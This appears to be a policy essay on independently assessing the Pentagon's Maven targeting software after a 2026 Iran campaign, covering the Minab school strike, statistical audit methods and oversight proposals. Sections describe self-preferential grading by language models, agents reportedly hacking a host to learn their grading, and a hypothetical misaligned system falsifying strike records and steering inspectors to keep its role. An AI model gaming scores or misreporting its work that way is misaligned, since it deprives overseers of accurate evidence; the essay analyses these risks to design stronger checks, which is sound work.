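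Minab could also support an argument for more automation. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. Such a check might well have caught the school, which had blue and pink walls. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, the program the system grew out of, blamed the people in charge, saying a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. That role gave him some reason not to blame the software, but the 2019 note supports his view.

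The school strike also casts doubt on the totals. The press reported that the military's own preliminary inquiry held the United States responsible for the strike. Four weeks later, the White House announced the 13,000 targets and claimed that all of them were legitimate military targets.

### The Pentagon's inquiry

The US military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages, according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July 2026 report by CNN's Zachary Cohen. The first two stages cover basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target. Only the third covers the strike's effect on the wider mission. Analysts, typically from the DIA, go through all the relevant intelligence to judge that effect and establish what happened.

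For the Minab strike, the military finished the first two stages within a week, and both indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage. A US official told Cohen that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it. There is a decent argument for replacing it, since the DIA had supplied the wrong label and would have been reviewing its own work. But one of Cohen's sources said the two reviews could have run at the same time, and the general's report went to Central Command, which had carried out the strike.

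Cohen's sources gave a less flattering explanation. In 2025 the DIA completed a third-stage assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites without being asked. The assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, and it infuriated the White House and Hegseth. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Cohen does not establish that the assessment was the reason, but other analysts could easily conclude that it was. Kuter's reaction was milder in 1944, when Arnold's historians disappointed the AAF and he only wanted to file their report.

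The general submitted an initial report in April. On July 13 the 25 senators asked for the complete version within a week, along with an unclassified version for the public. An official told CNN that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years. Trump told Fox News in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the investigation had been all but finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before November 3. The Pentagon had still not released the complete report on November 26, when O'Connor's article appeared.

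Publishing the investigation of the Minab strike would help, but an investigation of one strike can't establish an error rate for 13,000 targets. Investigators examined Minab because it went so badly wrong. A strike on a wrongly labeled but empty warehouse would probably have been counted as a success.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to a statistical test of Maven concerns a much earlier version in a smaller war. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars, examined Somalia, where American special forces began using Maven's computer vision in December 2017. He compared alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the results:

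| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths came from a rise in the rate to about 0.52 per strike. Maven was partly meant to find more targets, so it may have led to some of the extra strikes.

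Any of several other changes could also have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities," which loosened the rules for strikes there. Those rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders also gained the power to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

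To separate these causes, a study would need a comparison group like the Survey's unraided plants, such as a country where the US loosened its rules in the same way but did not use Maven. A list of the Somali strikes that used Maven would also help, but the Pentagon rarely discloses that information. Shabibi concedes that establishing AI's role across enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible." The title of The Intercept's version of his study, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, could lead readers to conclude that AI caused the rise, which his numbers don't establish.

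The study is better at testing the opposite claim, that Maven protects civilians. Palantir told Shabibi that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war," but he found no evidence that introducing it had reduced harm in Somalia. This doesn't prove that Maven had no benefit, since harm might have risen even more without it, but Palantir should be able to provide some evidence for its claim.

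Early Maven was also not very accurate. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the first models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had first trained the models on drone footage from there. They are also weak evidence of how accurate the software was in 2026.

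Even when AI software correctly detects a vehicle, people can misjudge who is in it. This may have happened during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm laborers on their way home. The military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review.

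### A larger role before the findings

In March 2026, with the 38-day campaign still under way and without waiting for the Minab findings, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a permanent program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. A program of record has an established place in the defense budget, so the change would give Maven the kind of peacetime role that airmen spent years seeking for the AAF. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the department had raised the ceiling on Maven's contract to more than $1 billion in 2025, before the war, so the war can't have caused all of Maven's growth.

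The number of Maven users doubled between January and September. Mazol said the military was spreading Maven to all its commands and to the National Guard Bureau, and that "everybody wants this" after seeing what it can do. He was also asking Congress to fund secure government data centers under the name "AI Arsenal." That same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data.

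Maven's popularity is some evidence that it is useful, because staff officers tend to avoid tools they find useless if they can, and Maven clearly saves them time. But they can judge how quickly it produces a target list much more easily than whether the list was right, especially when the third-stage review never happens.

Maven became a permanent program through a memo, whereas the airmen in 1947 had to get a law through Congress, where admirals who stood to lose by it could challenge their claims. The older systems Maven is replacing have no such defenders, and once they are gone, it will be harder to compare Maven with anything.

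### Points for hits in Ukraine

Ukraine is allocating equipment to drone units based on measured results while its war with Russia continues. The units upload video of their hits, officials verify the footage, and the units earn points to spend on drones and other equipment through an online market called Brave1. The BBC reported in July 2025 that destroying a tank earned 40 points and damaging one earned 20.

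This has advantages over counting targets. Someone outside the unit checks each claim, and the evidence is a recording rather than a pilot's memory. The people who need equipment also get the results during the war, instead of years later in a report. It makes sense for a government short of drones to send more of them to the units that use them best.

The points still measure damage. Whoever decides that a tank is worth 40 points is judging in advance how much destroying one will contribute. Units then have a reason to go after the targets worth the most points, whether or not those are the ones the front most needs destroyed, and to prefer hits that show up well on camera. The video comes from the operator's own drones, so the officials who check it see the target from the same angle as the crew that attacked it. As in Kosovo, a good enough decoy could fool them both, and the unit would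 receive more drones for hitting it.

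## When the AI system supplies the evidence about itself

Whoever assesses Maven after the Iran war may have to rely largely on Maven's own records. Those records could be better than anything the Survey or GAO had to work with, and an assessor who dismissed them all as suspect would have to depend on officers' memories instead.

### What the records could offer

Software can log each step as it happens, so an assessor depends less on people who forget what they did or write it down later in a way that suits them. The Army scored its Patriots partly from a spreadsheet of telephone calls, and Bensusan-Butt had only 633 photographs to check the RAF's claims. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly records of its Claude models at work, for cases where a model had gained unauthorized access to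 outside computer systems. With logs like these, an assessor could examine all 13,000 targets in Iran, not just the strikes that reached the news.

The logs have to be intact, though. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons research did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 people, many of them contractors, tested and rated its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting responsible also switched off the logging of flagged conversations. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and could search them afterward. But for eleven months its reviewers had no flagged conversations to examine, and a reviewer can easily take a lack of flags to mean that there was no misuse.

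An assessor could also replay an AI system's decisions, which no one can do with a general's. The Survey could not refight 1943 with a better target list. With a copy of the wartime software, an assessor could feed in the file on the Minab school again, correct the old label, and see whether the system still proposed a strike. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one rerun would prove little. The assessor would run each version many times and compare:

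effect of the label ≈ share of runs proposing the strike with the old label − share with the corrected label

Suppose the system proposed the strike in 90 of 100 runs with the old label and in 5 of 100 with the corrected one. The label would then account for 85 percentage points. If the system still proposed the strike in 70 runs with the corrected label, something else in the file must have driven the recommendation. This test resembles the Survey's comparison of raided and unraided plants, but avoids its main weakness because the two sets of runs differ only in the label. It still tests only the software, so it can't show whether an officer would have approved the strike anyway, or whether Iran would have fought differently.

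Replay requires the February 2026 version of the model and the settings and databases from that morning. The Pentagon has since turned to other companies' models, so an assessor would be testing a different system unless someone kept the old version. The model might also behave differently in a test. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, warned in a March review of Anthropic's safety evidence that a model's awareness of being tested could weaken the results.

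The last advantage is that software, unlike Orvil Anderson, has no career to protect and no service to promote. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) offers some evidence that this can help. It includes Claude's review of the company's draft assessment of Claude. Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew.

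The review took 24 minutes. Claude began by acknowledging its conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It called the draft largely faithful but said one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports," and it objected that Anthropic had removed a whole incident that could have been outlined. Claude also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about raising the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them but did not rewrite the report to address them.

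Few junior officers in 1945 would have written that about a general's draft. But the review is credible because Anthropic's staff could compare it with their own files. Outsiders can't do this for the missing incident, so they have to trust either the company or its model. Although an AI has no career to protect, the developer who trained it and the customer who bought it may both gain or lose a great deal from the verdict.

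### Gaps in the record

A complete log of what a system did can still omit what it failed to do. A perfect log of the Patriot launches at Dhahran would have had no entry for the Scud that hit the barracks, because no Patriot was fired at it. Similarly, if Maven never detected a missile launcher, its log would not show the miss.

Records can also exist without anyone looking at them. Anthropic found the first three of its unauthorized access incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complained that the company had noticed nothing until events at its rival OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he asked "So, are you sure you would notice?" of a company that relies on monitoring its logs.

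In August, while preparing files for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the first search had also missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to the 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

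Finding all four known cases is a useful but weak check on the search. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in sixteen (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06), if each is equally hard to find. The known cases also all came from tests built by one outside partner, so other kinds of incident might be harder to spot.

A similar limit applies to the contractor conversations. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan them, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 from people deliberately testing the safeguards, and 62 from neither group. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading flagged conversations can show how many were false alarms, but not how many harmful conversations Claude missed.

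More data can fill a gap if someone recorded the missing information. American crews had no recordings of the Patriot's timing fault, but Israeli recordings revealed it. If no one kept the evidence, an assessor can only report that it is missing and avoid treating the lack of evidence as a sign of success.

### Errors that targeting and damage assessment share

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado fighter for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. In the Patriot's own data, this would look like a successful interception. The Royal Air Force knew it was a mistake because it had lost an aircraft. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, an RAF inquiry blamed a combination of causes, including the way the Patriot classified targets and the rules for firing.

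People also make such errors without software. Lawfare recounts that a US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified them. The strike would count as a success if judged only by whether it hit the people it was aimed at.

AI makes the problem more likely to spread, because one system may both choose the target and judge the result. The Air Force's name for its targeting sequence, which Arquilla spells out, is "find, fix, track, target, engage and assess." If the final step uses the same label as the first, it can't reveal that the label was wrong. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 buildings, 50 of them wrongly labeled, and bombs destroy 90 percent of everything they are aimed at:

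| Wrongly labeled buildings | Successes the system reports | Real successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 50 | 900 | 855 |
| 200 | 900 | 720 |

The reported score stays the same however inaccurate the labels become. Scoring more strikes this way would make the 90 percent figure more precise but no more accurate. Even a few checks by people who did not start from the system's label would be more useful.

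An assessor also cannot use the system's confidence as a substitute. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an Air Force test of experimental target-recognition software. At first the software worked from slanted views, in which one sensor searched for a lone surface-to-surface missile. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25 percent of the time. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Simpson as saying that it was nevertheless "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time."

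Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. More data could have helped, but only if it included the overhead views that were missing. The test is old, so it is weak evidence of how accurate military AI is now. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* covers later trials, in which AI still made up some answers.

People can catch an AI system's confident errors if they know roughly what the answer should look like. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the Air Force official Luke Cropsey used this argument to support restricting what AI does. He said operators keep "a fairly good intuition" about the results when the uses are narrow. This is sensible, but the Pentagon has instead broadened what Maven does.

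### Models that grade their own work

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 show a related error in language models, which tend to grade their own output too generously. This is hard to measure, since a model may prefer its own answer because that answer really is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticizes early research on these grounds, pointing out that a strong model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker one may be right each time.

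Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, largely avoided the problem by using tasks that a computer could check. Some tasks required the model to obey instructions such as using no commas. Others required it to write code that passed a set of tests. The researchers then looked only at work that had failed, and counted how often a model wrongly passed it:

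self-preference ratio = rate of wrongly passing its own failures ÷ rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no favoritism. If a model wrongly passed 6 percent of its own failures and 4 percent of other models', its ratio would be 1.5. On the coding tasks, eight of the twelve models had ratios clearly above 1. Most were below 2.5, but OpenAI's GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20.

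GPT-5 still gave the correct verdict 97 percent of the time, because the ratio can become very large when a model almost never passes other models' failures. A good overall accuracy figure can therefore hide favoritism. A commander told only that the software was 97 percent accurate would not learn that it was far more lenient toward its own mistakes than toward other models'.

The cause might be innocent, since a model that misreads a task when writing the code may misread it the same way when grading. Whether it is innocent hardly matters to an assessor of air strikes, because a strike on the wrong building would be graded a success either way.

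Using a different model as the judge is only a partial remedy. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it. The reason, according to research cited in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), is that a model favors text that resembles what it would have written, whoever wrote it. Tailoring a model may also increase the bias. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which additional training made models better at recognizing their own output and more inclined to favor it.

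These experiments used text and code, and the models tested are no longer the newest, so the results cannot be used to estimate Maven's error rate, especially for its computer vision. The findings are most relevant when a language model such as Claude helps write a target recommendation and later reviews the report on the strike.

### Good scores instead of good results

Developers train an AI by adjusting it to produce more of whatever scores well. If the score is a poor measure of what they want, the AI still learns to raise the score. Suppose developers had trained targeting software on cockpit video of the strikes in Kosovo, where the Serbian army used decoy tanks, and had counted every fire as a destroyed tank. Because decoys left in the open are easier to spot than hidden tanks, the software would have learned to pick out decoys. Its measured success rate would have risen while the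 Serbian army lost fewer tanks.

Nobody in this example intends to deceive anyone. Ukraine's points system gives drone crews a similar incentive, but the crews also know which tanks are shooting at their own side, and that knowledge can restrain them. Software that receives only the score doesn't have that information.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. This happened during a test, not a military operation, but it is strong evidence that agents will sometimes seek a high score in ways their developers never intended.

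More data scored in the same way would make this failure worse, because each new strike would reinforce the wrong lesson. A different measure would help, such as how many tanks the enemy could still put into battle, but only as long as developers kept it out of training. That is hard to do. One criticism in Claude's review of the risk report was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of Anthropic's training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked in.

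### Deliberate distortion

A misaligned AI might distort the evidence on purpose if keeping its role served its aims. Suppose a command plans to replace its targeting system if the success rate falls below 80 percent. The system could report the clear cases honestly and record doubtful targets as destroyed. It could also direct investigators toward small, harmless mistakes. Deliberate distortion would appear mainly in strikes the system expected no one to check, whereas ordinary faults turn up whether or not people check a strike.

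No public evidence suggests that Maven or Claude did anything like this in the Iran war. In other settings, AI agents have misreported their own actions, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) ranks known incidents partly by how deceptive the agents were.

Collecting more records from the same system would not solve the problem, because a system that distorts its records can produce any number of them. The assessor needs evidence that the system could not alter. Replay might help to tell distortion from an ordinary fault. An assessor could submit the same damage photographs twice and mention in only one submission that a low score would lead to the system's replacement. If the scores differed, difficulty reading the photographs could not explain the difference. But a capable system might recognize the test, so identical scores would not rule out distortion.

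Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, argued that the model was unable to undermine the company's assessment of its alignment, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. This was reasonable, but the argument weakens as models improve. By August Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems, so it may well be writing some of the code that tests it. Britain's AI Security Institute reports a similar trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

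METR's review of Anthropic's August report is the best outside assessment of how far such arguments can go. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They also doubted that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk, which is the same defect as in a strike score that stays at 90 percent however many labels are wrong.

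The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, examples the company had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it but did neither.

METR had much more access for a second review, on the risk that AI would speed up AI research. In May, METR (2026) had written of Anthropic's earlier report on this subject, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In November, after seeing extensive private data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

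Readers can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was at least able to disclose the removal and list the kinds of evidence involved. A military assessment would probably face even more secrecy.

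Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with a flat no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, but they are less persuasive as reasons to dismiss its findings, because METR has repeatedly given Anthropic unwelcome conclusions, much as the Survey told the AAF that it had neglected German power stations.

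### The AAF had opponents

The AAF influenced the Survey's questions and supplied many of its records, and AAF officers argued over its drafts. An AI system could affect an assessment at the same points, even without any aims of its own. A system whose damage form has a box for "destroyed" but none for "wrong target" narrows the questions much as Colonel Koenig's staff papers did. At the drafting stage, a small staff with 13,000 strike files would probably ask a language model to summarize them. Arnold changed the meaning of his historians' report by leaving out the invasion, and a model could drop an equally important condition from hundreds of summaries. No one could compare the summaries with the original files unless the staff kept those files and read some of them.

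The Navy had strong reasons to challenge the AAF, and Admiral Ofstie had the drafts he needed to do it. Maven has few such opponents inside the military, but other companies would be glad to find fault with Palantir. The Washington Institute notes that one of them, Anduril, had its own software in the Iran war, a system called Lattice that combined sensor data. If Anduril kept separate records, they might reveal errors in Maven's, except where both systems drew on the same faulty source.

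Rival AI companies might also fail to challenge the claim that most needs testing, just as the AAF and the Navy did not challenge the Survey's claim about Japan's surrender. The companies compete for contracts, but they all gain if Congress concludes that AI makes bombing more effective.

The lack of enemy files is a bigger handicap. The United States did not occupy Iran, whose government is still in power and has no reason to open its archives. An assessor can use satellite images and reports from people on the ground, but for most of the 13,000 targets these will provide much less information than a factory's records would.

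In one respect, an AI is easier to examine than an air force. An assessor can give it a thousand imaginary campaigns with known results and measure how often it gives bombers too much credit, which nobody could have done with General Spaatz. But the AAF's desire for independence was well known in 1944, so readers could allow for that bias. If an AI were misaligned, even its developers might not know its aims, and an assessor could not tell which of its claims to discount.

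The airmen also disagreed among themselves. Officers like Colonel McCormick and Major Upton put their doubts in memoranda, which allowed Gentile to reconstruct how the AAF had shaped the Survey. A thousand copies of one model are much less likely to leave a written record of disagreement, even though they might produce far more text.

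## Running an assessment that does not rest on the system's own account

An assessor can use an AI system's records without trusting them if people outside the operator's organization set the questions, hold the records and choose which strikes to check. This procedure has eight steps. Auditors and weapons testers already follow some of them in peacetime, and the rest are proposals.

| Step | Status |
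|---|---|
| 1. Ask in the charter whether the system should hold its role at all | Proposal; the Survey's planners dropped a similar question |
| 2. Fix the measures before anyone knows the results | Established in weapons testing, a proposal for postwar assessments |
| 3. Give logs and model copies to a body outside the operator | Established for test data, a proposal for model copies |
| 4. Draw the inspection sites at random | Established in statistics and auditing, a proposal for air strikes |
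| 5. Compare the system with human staffs or older tools | Partly established, since GAO compared guided with unguided bombs after 1991; a controlled trial is a proposal |
| 6. Keep the system out of the drafting | Proposal |
| 7. Publish dissents | Partly established, since GAO reports where the Pentagon disagrees with it |
| 8. Let the wartime role lapse unless Congress renews it | Proposal, with a precedent in the AAF's wartime powers |

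### The charter and the measures

For Maven, the charter would direct the assessor to the question of whether the software should keep ranking and assigning targets, do a smaller job, or do neither. An assessor told only to measure Maven's effects could suggest many improvements without considering whether officers with simpler tools would do as well. The Economic Objectives Unit rightly warned in 1944 that very broad questions invite speculation, and "Does AI win wars?" would be too broad in this way. The charter's question is narrow enough to answer, because an assessor can test Maven against whoever would otherwise do the job.

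The charter should also list the possible decisions and the findings that would lead to each. For example, Congress might decide that Maven may no longer propose targets in towns if more than one strike in 100 hit something the software had mislabeled. The threshold is a political choice, and writing it down early makes it harder to change later.

Officials scoring the Patriot moved from "intercepted" to "successfully engaged" to destroyed warheads, and the wording may be shifting in a similar way for the Iran campaign. According to *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), by the Inspector General of the Department of War (now a secondary title of the Defense Department), the campaign began as an effort to "destroy Iran's ability to project military power" in the region. Admiral Cooper later said the campaign had *degraded* that ability. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had used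 both words to describe the mission, so Cooper was not necessarily lowering the aim. But an assessor can't score a campaign against an aim that covers both destroying and degrading. Central Command also told the inspector general that it had kept adjusting the mission after the war began, and the full mission statement is classified.

Weapons testers deal with this by agreeing on a plan before the trial. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently judges whether new weapons work. It approved 70 operational test plans in fiscal 2009, according to its activity summary. A postwar assessor cannot fully copy this, because everyone already knows that Iran kept fighting. But no outside body has checked most of the 13,000 targets, so an assessor could still publish a definition of a successful strike before opening the logs. The definition should separate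 three things: whether the target was what the system had labeled it, whether the strike damaged it as intended, and whether the enemy lost something it needed.

### Who keeps the records

The outside body needs the target proposals, the data behind them, the officers' approvals, the damage scores, and a working copy of each version of the model with its settings. Ideally it receives them within hours of each strike, so that it can detect later edits by comparing copies. The logs should also record which strikes used the system, information the Pentagon still treats as secret for Maven's early years.

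The list of strikes itself needs to be checked against a record that the system doesn't produce, such as ammunition accounts. The inspector general put the cost of munitions used in the Iran campaign at $22.3 billion as of June 29, so someone is already tracking munitions for reasons unrelated to Maven. If the military issued far more bombs than the logged strikes could have used, the logs are probably incomplete.

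An arrangement with an outside custodian can easily fail, as the Pentagon learned in 2025. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research center, managed the department's raw test data. After Defense Secretary Hegseth made cuts to the test office, the institute received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for that office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months.

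GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the department needs its own data repository. A repository would protect the testers from another canceled contract, but it would leave the evidence about a wartime AI system with the operator's superiors. It would be better to keep one copy of the evidence in the department for daily use and another with a body that answers to Congress. But the second copy would also give foreign intelligence services another place to steal a working model of American targeting software. GAO, or any other body that held it, would have to build up secure computers and a staff able to run the model.

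### Checking 400 strikes out of 10,000

Suppose an AI system has scored 10,000 strikes and called 9,000 of them successes, a rate of 90 percent. Inspectors draw 400 strikes at random and judge each one without seeing the system's score. They find:

| System's score | Strikes inspected | Real successes |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 360 | 270 |
| Failure | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 400 | 274 |

The estimated true rate is 274 ÷ 400, or 68.5 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error is:

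1.96 × √(0.685 × 0.315 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.046

So the true rate is probably between 64 and 73 percent, and the system's reported rate is about 20 points too high. The margin of error depends almost entirely on how many strikes the inspectors check, not on the total number of strikes. To halve it, they would have to check 1,600 strikes.

It is tempting to get more out of the 9,600 scores that nobody checked. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method for combining a large set of machine predictions with a small set of trusted measurements. It takes the system's average over everything and subtracts the average error found in the sample:

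corrected rate = (average of f over all N strikes) − (average of f − Y over the n inspected strikes)

Here f is the system's score for a strike and Y is the inspectors' score, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the example, f − Y is 1 for the 90 false successes, −1 for the 4 false failures, and 0 for the rest. The average error is 86 ÷ 400, or 21.5 points. Subtracting it from the system's claimed success rate of 90 percent gives a corrected rate of 68.5 percent. This matches the simple estimate exactly because the sample happened to contain the same share of claimed successes as the whole set.

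The correction is useful mainly for its smaller margin of error:

1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) ÷ n + variance of f ÷ N) = 1.96 × √(0.189 ÷ 400 + 0.09 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.043

The margin of error shrinks only from 4.6 points to 4.3, about what the inspectors would gain by checking another 50 strikes. The system's scores for the unchecked strikes add so little because they are often wrong. If the system had been wrong about only 20 of the 400 strikes, with 16 false successes and 4 false failures, the correction would have cut the margin from 3.3 points to 2.2.

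If the scores are bad enough, the correction can give a wider margin than the sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the machine's scores less weight when they are less informative. In the example, this lowers the margin to about 4.1 points, which is still a small gain.

Random samples can also easily miss rare disasters. If one strike in 1,000 hit a place like the school at Minab, a random sample of 400 would have a 67 percent chance of including none of them. Inspectors who found none still could not confidently rule out as many as 75 such strikes among the 10,000. So an assessor should separately check the most worrying strikes, such as those based on intelligence that was years out of date, and keep the results out of the overall rate.

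### If the system chooses the sites

All of this arithmetic assumes a random draw. Suppose instead that the system plans the inspectors' visits, while the inspectors themselves remain perfectly honest. It again sends them to 360 claimed successes and 40 claimed failures:

| How the 400 sites are chosen | False successes found | False failures found | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 90 | 4 | 68.5% ± 4.3 |
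| By the system, mostly where its images are clear | 18 | 2 | 86% ± 2.2 |
| By the system, only where its score is right | 0 | 0 | 90% ± 0.6 |

In the worst case, the inspectors found no errors, so the formula had nothing to subtract. The corrected rate is wrong by more than 21 points, but its margin is about one-seventh as wide as the honest result's, so a reader who saw only the results would trust this one most.

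This can happen even if the system isn't misaligned. An ordinary scheduling tool that favors clear images and passable roads could easily send inspectors to the strikes that were easiest to score.

Inspectors also need to keep the draw secret until the system's scores are fixed. Otherwise the system could correct its scores for those 400 strikes and leave the rest alone. The formula would again find no errors, and the corrected rate would be 89 percent, although only 68.5 percent of the inspected strikes had succeeded. To guard against this, an assessor can seal a copy of all 10,000 scores, then draw the numbers in public, and publish the simple rate beside the corrected one. A large gap between the two rates would show that something had gone wrong.

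### Comparing, drafting and dissenting

Nobody can say whether a success rate of 68.5 percent is a reason to drop the system without knowing how well people would have done. A trial could give the same target files to two staffs, one using Maven and the other using the tools that Maven replaced. The organizers would assign officers to the staffs at random and plant known errors in the files, such as a school still coded as a military building. They would then record how many errors each staff caught and how long it took.

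The deadline could decide the result, because the advantage shifts from the software to people as the time allowed grows. The fairest approach is to run the trial twice, once at the pace of the war's busiest days and once with several weeks to prepare. Maven might well do better than people both times, and an assessor has to be willing to report that. People made the fatal misidentification in Afghanistan in 2021 without its help.

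Keeping the system out of the drafting is practical because analysts only need to read the files on the 400 inspected strikes, not all 10,000. Ten analysts reading eight files a day each can finish in a working week. A language model could still help them search the archive, as long as a person checks every finding against the original record. Replacing the assessed model with a rival company's is not enough, because panels of different models still showed some favoritism. Any comment from the developer's own model can go in the appendix under that model's name, as Claude's did in Anthropic's risk report.

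Dissents belong in the summary, since most legislators won't read anything else. GAO already prints agencies' disagreements alongside its findings. When it made 13 recommendations on weapons testing in December 2025, it recorded that the Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Admiral Ofstie had no such space for dissent at the Survey, though he did have a veto. A postwar assessment should give each of its division heads a page to disagree alongside the findings, without the power to block them.

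### Letting the role lapse

The AAF's wartime powers were due to expire six months after the war, so the airmen had to ask Congress for a law. Maven is already a permanent program, so it will face no similar deadline unless Congress sets one. Congress could, for example, end funding for Maven's targeting role on a fixed date unless it votes to continue the funding after receiving the assessment.

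At present the Pentagon loses little by holding back the Minab investigation, because Maven's budget continues either way. With an expiry date, missing evidence would put the program at risk, so its supporters would have a reason to press for publication.

Congress would have to decide what lapses. Cutting off the whole system overnight could endanger troops who rely on it for warnings and maps, so only its authority to propose targets and score strikes should expire. The charter should name the staff and tools that would take over, and allow one short extension if fighting is under way. An expiry date would force Congress to make a decision, but members might renew the role without reading the assessment. Most of the important people had made up their minds about an independent Air Force before the Survey's last summary came out, and the same could happen before a vote on Maven.

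### Who could do the work

The Pentagon's test office has the most relevant skills. Congress created it in 1983 after a series of scandals, including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, and it reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The office had been authorized to employ 126 civilians and had filled 106 of those posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

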